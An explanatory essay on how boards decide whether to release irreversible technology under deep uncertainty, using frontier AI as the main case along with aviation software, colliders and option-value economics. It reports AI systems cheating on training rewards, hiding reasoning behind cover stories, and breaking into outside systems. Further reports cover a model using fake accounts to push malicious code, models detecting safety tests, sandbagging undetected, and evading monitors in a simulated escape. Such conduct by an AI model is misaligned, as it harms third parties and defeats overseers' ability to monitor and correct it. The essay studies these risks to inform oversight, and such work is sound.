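# How boards and executives decide on irreversible technology releases whose risks they cannot evaluate

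## What the decision is and who makes it

A board of directors or a chief executive sometimes has to decide whether to release a technology that could do irreversible harm, when nobody involved can say how likely that harm is. Makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors have faced versions of this decision. At the end of 2026, the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) face it most openly. Releasing, or deploying, a technology means making it available for use, and a company can do that for its own staff long before it does so for the public.

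Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, hold models far more powerful than anything they sell. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described systems that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. As models improve, they also get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but according to these sources, the newest models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce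 a cover story.

Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it may hold back even when this costs it money, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, so the article doesn't show what share of staff agree with them. But neither company disputed that the models are hard to control in the replies that Mills quoted.

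Seven weeks earlier, on 5 October, the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, pressed representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that none of the four could say how big the risk is. The reply from OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer, quoted in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), began "I don't know". Dwyer added that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, since no such level was acceptable, and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best". *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), published before the hearing, named Anthropic's witness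 as Logan Graham. He should have been the best placed of the witnesses to give a figure, because he heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's own models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who testified under subpoena, gave a reason why the number is missing. He said that AI systems are grown through training more than they are designed, which makes the field "more like psychology than engineering", and that developers are already poor at noticing when a model's aims differ from the ones they intended. He feared that a company would think it had solved the problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". Kokotajlo is a long-standing critic of the industry, and his prediction is hard to check, but he also gave an example that is easier to check. OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents in an internal test reached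 the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Kokotajlo told the council that those agents had reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done.

### Irreversibility

A step is irreversible when nobody can undo its harm or its spread with acceptable effort and expense, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. Sometimes only one of the two can be undone. The maker of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, took it off the German market in November 1961, within weeks of a doctor's warning that it caused birth defects. By then thousands of children had malformed limbs, and the company could not undo those injuries.

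Companies release AI models in several ways, which differ in how easily the company can withdraw the model and undo its effects. A hosted model stays on the company's own computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The company can switch it off in minutes, but whatever users have already made with it remains, including software, instructions for doing harm, and smaller models that other developers have trained on its answers. Switching it off also gets harder as people come to depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, nothing technical prevented the withdrawal, but users complained so loudly that the company gave GPT-4o back to paying customers within days.

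Releasing a model's weights for download is nearly irreversible. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model, share it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the file from its own website, but it can't delete other people's copies.

Internal use looks milder than either, and some of Axios's sources favour it. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against treating it as harmless, because those agents were in a test and no customer had access to them. Internal use could also cause harm more slowly. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". If he is right, a fault in an internal model can spread to the systems the company builds next, including those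 it later uses to check for faults. This is Coxon's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests one reason for Anthropic's remark that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

An off switch also helps only if the company notices that it should use it. If a hosted model does damage for a week before anyone notices, being able to stop it in a minute doesn't prevent that week of damage. A director therefore needs to know whether the company can turn the model off, how it would find out that it needed to, and how long finding out would take.

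### Known risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Safety engineers have an established routine for dangerous products, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes in a review of the field. The paper defines risk as the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm, a definition taken from an international guide for writers of safety standards. An organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each event would be, compares the estimates with the level it chose, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

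The routine works for known risks. An airline can look up how often a given type of engine has failed over millions of flight hours. From those records it can estimate how many engines will fail, though not which ones, and two competent analysts with the same records will arrive at about the same figure.

Under deep uncertainty, the estimating step of the routine fails because the people deciding can name the bad outcome but cannot agree on a probability for it, or cannot justify the one they have. The council hearing is a clear example. Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, and Dwyer did not know. All three had worked in the industry, and there is no record of past takeovers against which to check their views. Ziosi and colleagues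 also find no stable scientific consensus in the research literature, which they attribute to the speed of technological change.

Under ignorance, decision-makers cannot begin to evaluate a harm because nobody has thought of it. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they checked whether the gases were poisonous or flammable and correctly concluded that they were neither. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not show until 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. More careful testing for toxicity and flammability would not have revealed this.

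Some ignorance is avoidable. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Such a list is hard to make because what a model can do depends on how users prompt it and which tools and other software they connect it to, and because methods for anticipating misuse are immature. Still, a board can distinguish harms that nobody could have foreseen from harms that nobody looked for by asking who did the looking and for how long. Better tests would help with some of this, but only with what a test can detect.

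The distinction matters because a director who mistakes deep uncertainty for known risk will ask for a number, and someone can always supply one. The director may then trust that number as much as they would trust the airline's engine records.

### False approval and false refusal

A board can err by approving a technology that turns out to be dangerous (false approval) or by refusing or delaying one that would have been safe (false refusal). Greater caution makes false approval less likely but false refusal more likely, unless the company also learns something new.

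How far to lean depends on what each mistake costs. Let *L* be the loss if the company approves and the technology is dangerous, *G* the benefit it forgoes by refusing a technology that is safe, and *p* the probability of danger. Approval has the lower expected loss only when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *G*, or in other words *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The break-even probability is 1 per cent if the disaster would be 99 times as bad as the lost benefit, and 0.01 per cent if it would be 9,999 times as bad.

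On this arithmetic, Dwyer's answer to the council was more defensible than Menin allowed. When the possible loss is human extinction, or anything near it, 1 per cent and 20 per cent are both too high, and the difference between them should not change the decision. But the decision still requires an estimate, so Menin was entitled to keep asking. Anyone who says that 1 per cent is far too high a risk has to show that the true figure is much lower, and the companies lack evidence good enough to tell one in ten thousand from one in fifty.

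The two mistakes also harm different people, and one is easier to detect than the other. A false approval mostly harms people outside the company, and the harm tends to be visible, with somebody to blame. A false refusal loses the company revenue straight away and deprives would-be users of something they may never have heard of. Usually nobody learns that the refusal was a mistake, because a product that is never released can't be shown to be safe in use. A drug regulator has reason to be too cautious, since it takes the blame for a bad approval and little for a slow one. An executive whose company needs the revenue has reason to be too bold, at least where the harm would fall on others.

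A board that wrongly refuses a release can often change its mind the next year, but the delay can still cause irreversible harm. If the technology would have cured people, some of those who died in the meantime would have lived. Leaning towards caution is therefore justified only if wrongly approving the release would do much more harm than wrongly refusing it, or harm that is much harder to recover from. The board should be able to explain why it believes this about the product it is considering.

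### The board and the executives

A board of directors is a small group, often about ten people, that meets a few times a year. Most directors have other jobs. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. It approves strategy and the largest commitments of money, and it oversees how the company handles serious risks, sometimes through a safety committee, a group of directors with authority over safety decisions. The executives run the company. They choose what to build, how much to spend on testing and when a product is ready, and most launches never come before the board. Which ones do depends on the company's rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each made special arrangements. When the rules don't cover a launch, the chief executive mostly decides whether to bring it to the board.

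Directors depend on executives for what they know. The people who built a new model understand it best, and they generally want to see it used. Their reputations, and often their pay, are tied to it. Testers write up their results with all the qualifications, a manager condenses them for an executive, and the executive's staff turn that summary into a few slides for a meeting with other items on the agenda. Each time the results are shortened, someone has to decide what is minor enough to cut. A sentence such as "we could not rule out that the model recognised the test" is easy to cut because it reports no finding. The board can therefore end up more confident in the results than the testers were, even if everyone involved is honest.

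There are good reasons for the arrangement. Ten part-time directors cannot usefully read raw test results, and a chief executive has plenty to lose from a catastrophe. But the executives may not have a clear view either. Several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and the board is even further removed. A summary also cannot include what the company has not detected. In the days before OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in, even an honest report to its directors would have omitted it.

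### The answers open to a board

The board can approve the release without conditions. It then accepts every residual doubt, meaning every known, unfixed weakness in the argument for safety, whether or not anyone has listed it. It can also approve with conditions, for instance that the model stays a hosted service, or that outsiders use it only through products for particular fields such as mathematics, which some in the industry favour. Conditions need someone who checks them and can stop the release if the company breaks them.

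A staged release gives access in steps, and the company can stop before each new one. This works well for hosted services, where early users may reveal a problem while there are still few of them. It works poorly for model weights, because people who receive them can pass them on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, but about a week later somebody posted them online for everyone, and Meta could no longer limit access.

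The board can also delay, as Anthropic did when it put off training a model until it had improved security. Delay is most useful when the company can say what it expects to learn or fix in the meantime. Or the board can refuse the public release, the internal release, or the training itself. Dwyer's standard applies to training, before there is anything to release. If a board first hears of a model when the marketing plan is ready, the executives have in practice already decided to train it and release it internally.

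Delay also requires someone who can make the project wait. Turner told the council about trying to change the terms of a Google contract with the Pentagon. According to Turner, as reported by Gioino, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, received 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures and asked two senior policy executives to evaluate them. The executives never finished, and Google signed the contract while they still had the proposals.

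## What testing can and cannot show before release

Executives who ask a board to approve a release usually bring test results. The most reassuring result is that the system never failed. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many times they tested it.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that testers run it *n* times, independently, without seeing a failure. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers don't know *p*, but they can ask how large it would have to be before a clean record like theirs became surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The boundary lies where

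(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. To support a claim that a system fails at most once in a million uses, a company needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a service that people use a million times a day would fail about once a day.

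A test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were one in a thousand or one in a billion, 300 trials would probably all be clean, so a director who hears "we ran it 300 times and it never happened" has learned only that the failure is probably not common.

Even that depends on some assumptions. The trials have to be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The trials also have to resemble real use, and somebody has to notice every failure. The system must stay the same, so if engineers retrain a model after testing it, strictly speaking they have to start counting again.

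A developer can miss serious incidents in its own test records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and a model without internet access could hardly have broken into anything outside. A rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, would therefore understate how often the models broke into outside systems in tests where that was possible.

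### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this for a piece of software takes three billion hours of running without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

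*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods could not feasibly measure reliability at the level such software needs. The paper also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but found that they still require far too much testing. Another approach it considered is to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version can cover for another. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and fail independently, they will fail together only once in 100 million. But nobody can confirm the independence by experiment, because observing such rare joint failures takes as many tests as checking the whole system directly. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 separately written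 versions of one program through a million test cases, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence predicted.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by working out what an engineer can predict from a record without failures. If the engineer initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t* / (*t* + *s*). A year without a failure therefore gives even odds of a second. To be 99 per cent sure of the next 1,000 hours, the engineer first needs 99,000 hours without a failure. Anyone who claims much more than this must have had strong grounds for confidence before testing began, and the claim then rests more on those grounds than on the tests.

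In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advised engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible because much depends on the target failure rate. If a shutdown system is allowed to fail once in a thousand demands, a company can feasibly test it, since it needs only about 3,000 tests without a failure.

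Aviation authorities continued to certify aircraft that depend on software, and these aircraft have mostly been very safe, so a system can be safe even if testing cannot prove it. The authorities relied largely on evidence about how engineers had specified, written and checked the code. Developers of AI models have much less evidence of that kind, because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line.

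### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where nobody can run enough tests, experts calculate. Physicists did this for particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out a gap in all such calculations. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

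P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose the calculated risk of catastrophe in a report is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument behind it looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe still happens is just under one in a billion (10⁻⁹ × 0.999). The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is one in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³). The total risk is slightly more than one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.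 A board that receives a figure like this should focus on having people check the argument.

One in a thousand may be too low a guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if they all received the scrutiny that top journals receive. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have every reason to be careful, yet they get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Experts can also use the wrong model or the wrong theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

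The collider reports had a flaw too. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent. The reassurance rested partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a mistake the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected bound was lower still, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the mistake had not led the experts to understate the risk.

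One objection is that doubt about an argument could equally mean that the true risk is lower. That's fair for an estimate of 10 per cent, where the correction hardly matters. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher and only negligibly lower. *Probing the Improbable* also answers the objection that this reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that harmless either. With no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. The paper also applies the formula to itself. If there is a 90 per cent chance that its own method is wrong, the report that estimated a one-in-a-billion risk still implies a risk of about one in ten million.

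The weakest number is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be, and a physicist could reasonably set it far below one in a thousand for a collider. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has since run without a catastrophe, but that would also have been likely if the risk had been one in a million. Experts sometimes claim more certainty than any argument could support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. When an estimate is that low, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

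Experts can reduce the second term by finding a further argument that would hold even if the first failed. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this for the same collider. They argued that any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should also be unable to shed its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made black holes that did the feared damage. If both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars would still rule out a black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

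No AI developer can offer a figure like one in a billion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a qualitative argument instead. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely to be both present throughout a model's behaviour and unknown to the company. It supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This resembles the physicists' approach, and it works to the extent that the four claims could fail separately. But one draws on experience with earlier models and another on an assessment of the current ones. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, both could be wrong for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

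### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Companies also run tests to show that a model lacks the ability to do something dangerous. This works as long as the model fails the hard tasks. Once it passes nearly all of them, the test no longer shows any upper limit on its ability.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart, added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and reported that some abilities were still growing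 exponentially. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and one obvious reason is the amount of work involved. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the models' horizon may have doubled again by the time that work is finished.

Automatic marking also limits what tests can show, because it remains unclear how far progress on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to those that it can't. METR's newer tasks include some that call for judgement. In one, which only people could mark, models had to design evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. That is evidence of a weakness in the models.

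The trend in AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 20 hours could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. Equal multiples of time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A board should treat a time horizon quoted in hours as a rough figure, and a 50 per cent success rate is little guide to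 what a model might manage given a hundred attempts.

### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. That is a reasonable assumption for a bridge under a test load, but an AI model may behave differently if it can detect the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

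A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving any differently, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't measure how often suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic has come closer to measuring that by examining activity inside the model. On this evidence, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

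A company that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can normally bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent. In the worst case, though, the model misbehaves only in runs it does not identify as possible tests. If it identifies 96 per cent of the 3,000 runs as possible tests, only 120 of them provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and the bound rises to 2.5 per cent. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the company can't rule it out by running more tests of the same kind, because a model that recognised every test would pass them all.

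A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less reason to discount bad results than good ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, the earlier model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as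 important evidence even when the model seems to have believed that nothing was real.

The attack did no real-world harm, but AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Testing a dangerous system can be dangerous, so a board that asks for more tests should also ask where the company will run them.

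### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers also monitor what a model does, and much of this monitoring depends on reading the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch undesirable behavior, "has decreased" relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors.

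These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. In its other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. However, the trend extends beyond one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

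凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on that research, gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that take about 6 minutes, so a monitor that reads a model's working now sees less of its reasoning. AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected version, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or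 takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Testing is still very good at finding common faults. If a model misbehaves in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 43 runs is about one in 15,000. AISI discovered that something was wrong with Mythos 5 without needing millions of trials, and Anthropic could start investigating a fault that it might otherwise have found only after customers were using the model.

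Tests can also compare a new model with an old one. About 200 runs of each model are usually enough to detect that a fault has fallen from 20 per cent of runs to 10. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in simulation and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The best reason to rely on such a comparison is that people have already used the old model. If it went through months of heavy use without a disaster, and the new one behaves better on the same tests, the company has some real-world evidence as well as laboratory results. Many errors in the tests also affect both models equally and so cancel out, much as METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures.

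Some errors don't cancel out, though. Suppose that monitors catch 80 per cent of the old model's misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of the new one's. If both models misbehave equally often, the new one will receive half as many flags. Nothing in OpenAI's overview shows that these figures apply to Astra, but OpenAI did find Astra harder to monitor, so a director should ask how much of the fall in flags could come from missed misbehaviour. One way to find out is to plant known examples of misbehaviour in both models' records and count how many the monitors catch, although planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

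Test results are also hard to interpret when a model may recognize that it is being tested. After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or greater awareness of being evaluated could explain the improvement. If it came from training, it should carry over to ordinary use, but if it came from awareness, it might not.

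Even a real improvement does not show that the new model is safe enough. Halving an unknown rate of misbehavior still leaves the rate unknown, and a model that misbehaves half as often but does three times as much work will cause more incidents than its predecessor. Each incident may also be worse. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyber ability the company classes as Critical. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Sol's record in use cannot show what happens when a model with that ability misbehaves, because Sol did not have it.

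## When waiting is worth what it costs

If a board is still unsure after testing, it can delay the decision to learn more. Economists have worked out when the benefits of waiting outweigh the losses. Their method requires estimates that a board may not have, but it shows which estimates matter most.

Suppose that a company could release a product to the public today. If the product is safe, the release brings a gain of 100. If it is dangerous, the release brings a loss of 1,000, counting the harm to everyone and not just to the company. The directors put the chance of danger at 5 per cent. Releasing now is then worth

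0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Refusing for good is worth 0, so if the choice were now or never, the board should release.

Now suppose the board can also wait a year, which cuts the gain from 100 to 90 but shows for certain whether the product is dangerous. There is a 95 per cent chance that it proves safe, in which case the board releases it and gains 90. Otherwise the board does not release it and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, nearly twice that of releasing now. Waiting reduces the expected gain by 9.5 but avoids an expected loss of 50.

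If the board learns nothing during the year, it faces the same risk for a smaller benefit. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 90 − 50 = 35.5, less than the 45 from releasing immediately. A board that would release the product whatever the investigators found also ends up with 35.5, however good the investigation is. Delay is therefore only valuable if the board might learn something that changes its decision.

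### Option value

Two papers introduced this reasoning to economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows what it would be worth if left alone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but they can't bring back the forest once it is gone. Both papers showed that planners choose the irreversible step too often if they use today's average estimate of the benefits and ignore what they will learn later. This is true even if they care only about the average outcome and not about risk.

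Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. A company that can build a factory now or later holds something similar, which economists call a real option. Building the factory uses up the option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the option's value as part of the cost of building. In the example, an immediate release has to be worth more than the 85.5 that the board could expect by waiting for a perfect study, not just more than nothing.

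*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes two quantities that people call "option value." The quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is what learning adds once the board has decided to wait. Here it is 85.5 − 35.5 = 50. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the board gains from being able to wait, compared with its best now-or-never choice. Here it is 85.5 − 45 = 40.5. A board that receives a report on the value of waiting should ask which one it gives, because the quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If a weaker study had a quasi-option value of 7.5, waiting for it would be worth 35.5 + 7.5 = 43, which is less than 45, so the board should release now.

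Refusing or delaying can be irreversible too. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) studied a government deciding whether to control pollution. If it builds a treatment plant and the lake turns out not to have been in danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the fish die out, cleaning the water later may not bring them back. In this case, the value of later information favours acting early. Their correction is the value of that information if the government acts now, minus its value if it doesn't. A board should make the same comparison when deciding whether to release a medicine that could save lives.

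The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can obtain the missing information. It also summarises a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. A board could likewise spend too long estimating the value of waiting when its main problem is the lack of a good estimate of the harm.

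### How much a study has to find

Most studies fall between revealing everything and revealing nothing. Let *d* be the share of dangerous products that a year of study would catch, and suppose that the study never raises a false alarm. The board then avoids a share *d* of the expected loss of 50, so waiting is worth

35.5 + 50*d*.

This is more than 45 when *d* is above 0.19. A study that would catch only one danger in five is therefore just worth a year's delay, because the possible loss is much larger than the cost of waiting.

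False alarms raise the share of dangers the study must detect to justify the wait. If the study would also wrongly flag one safe product in ten as dangerous, and the board would follow its findings, the company loses a tenth of the 85.5 it expects from safe products. The study then has to detect at least 36 per cent of dangers.

The answer also depends on the 5 per cent chance of danger, which directors under deep uncertainty can't agree on. If the study gives no false alarms, a director who puts the chance at 2 per cent should wait a year only if the study catches at least 49 per cent of dangers. At a 1 per cent chance, it would have to catch 99 per cent, and below 1 per cent no study justifies a year's delay. But directors don't always have to agree on the probability. If one believes it is 2 per cent and another 5 per cent, both should vote to wait for a study that catches half of all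 dangers.

They do need some idea of *d*, and a company can get one by planting a danger and seeing whether investigators find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The result suggests that *d* depends heavily on what investigators are allowed to see. But four teams and one planted objective are far too few to give a reliable *d*, and real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones.

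### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the example so far, a company can learn about a product without releasing it. Economists who have modelled the spread of AI disagree about whether companies can do this, so their advice differs.

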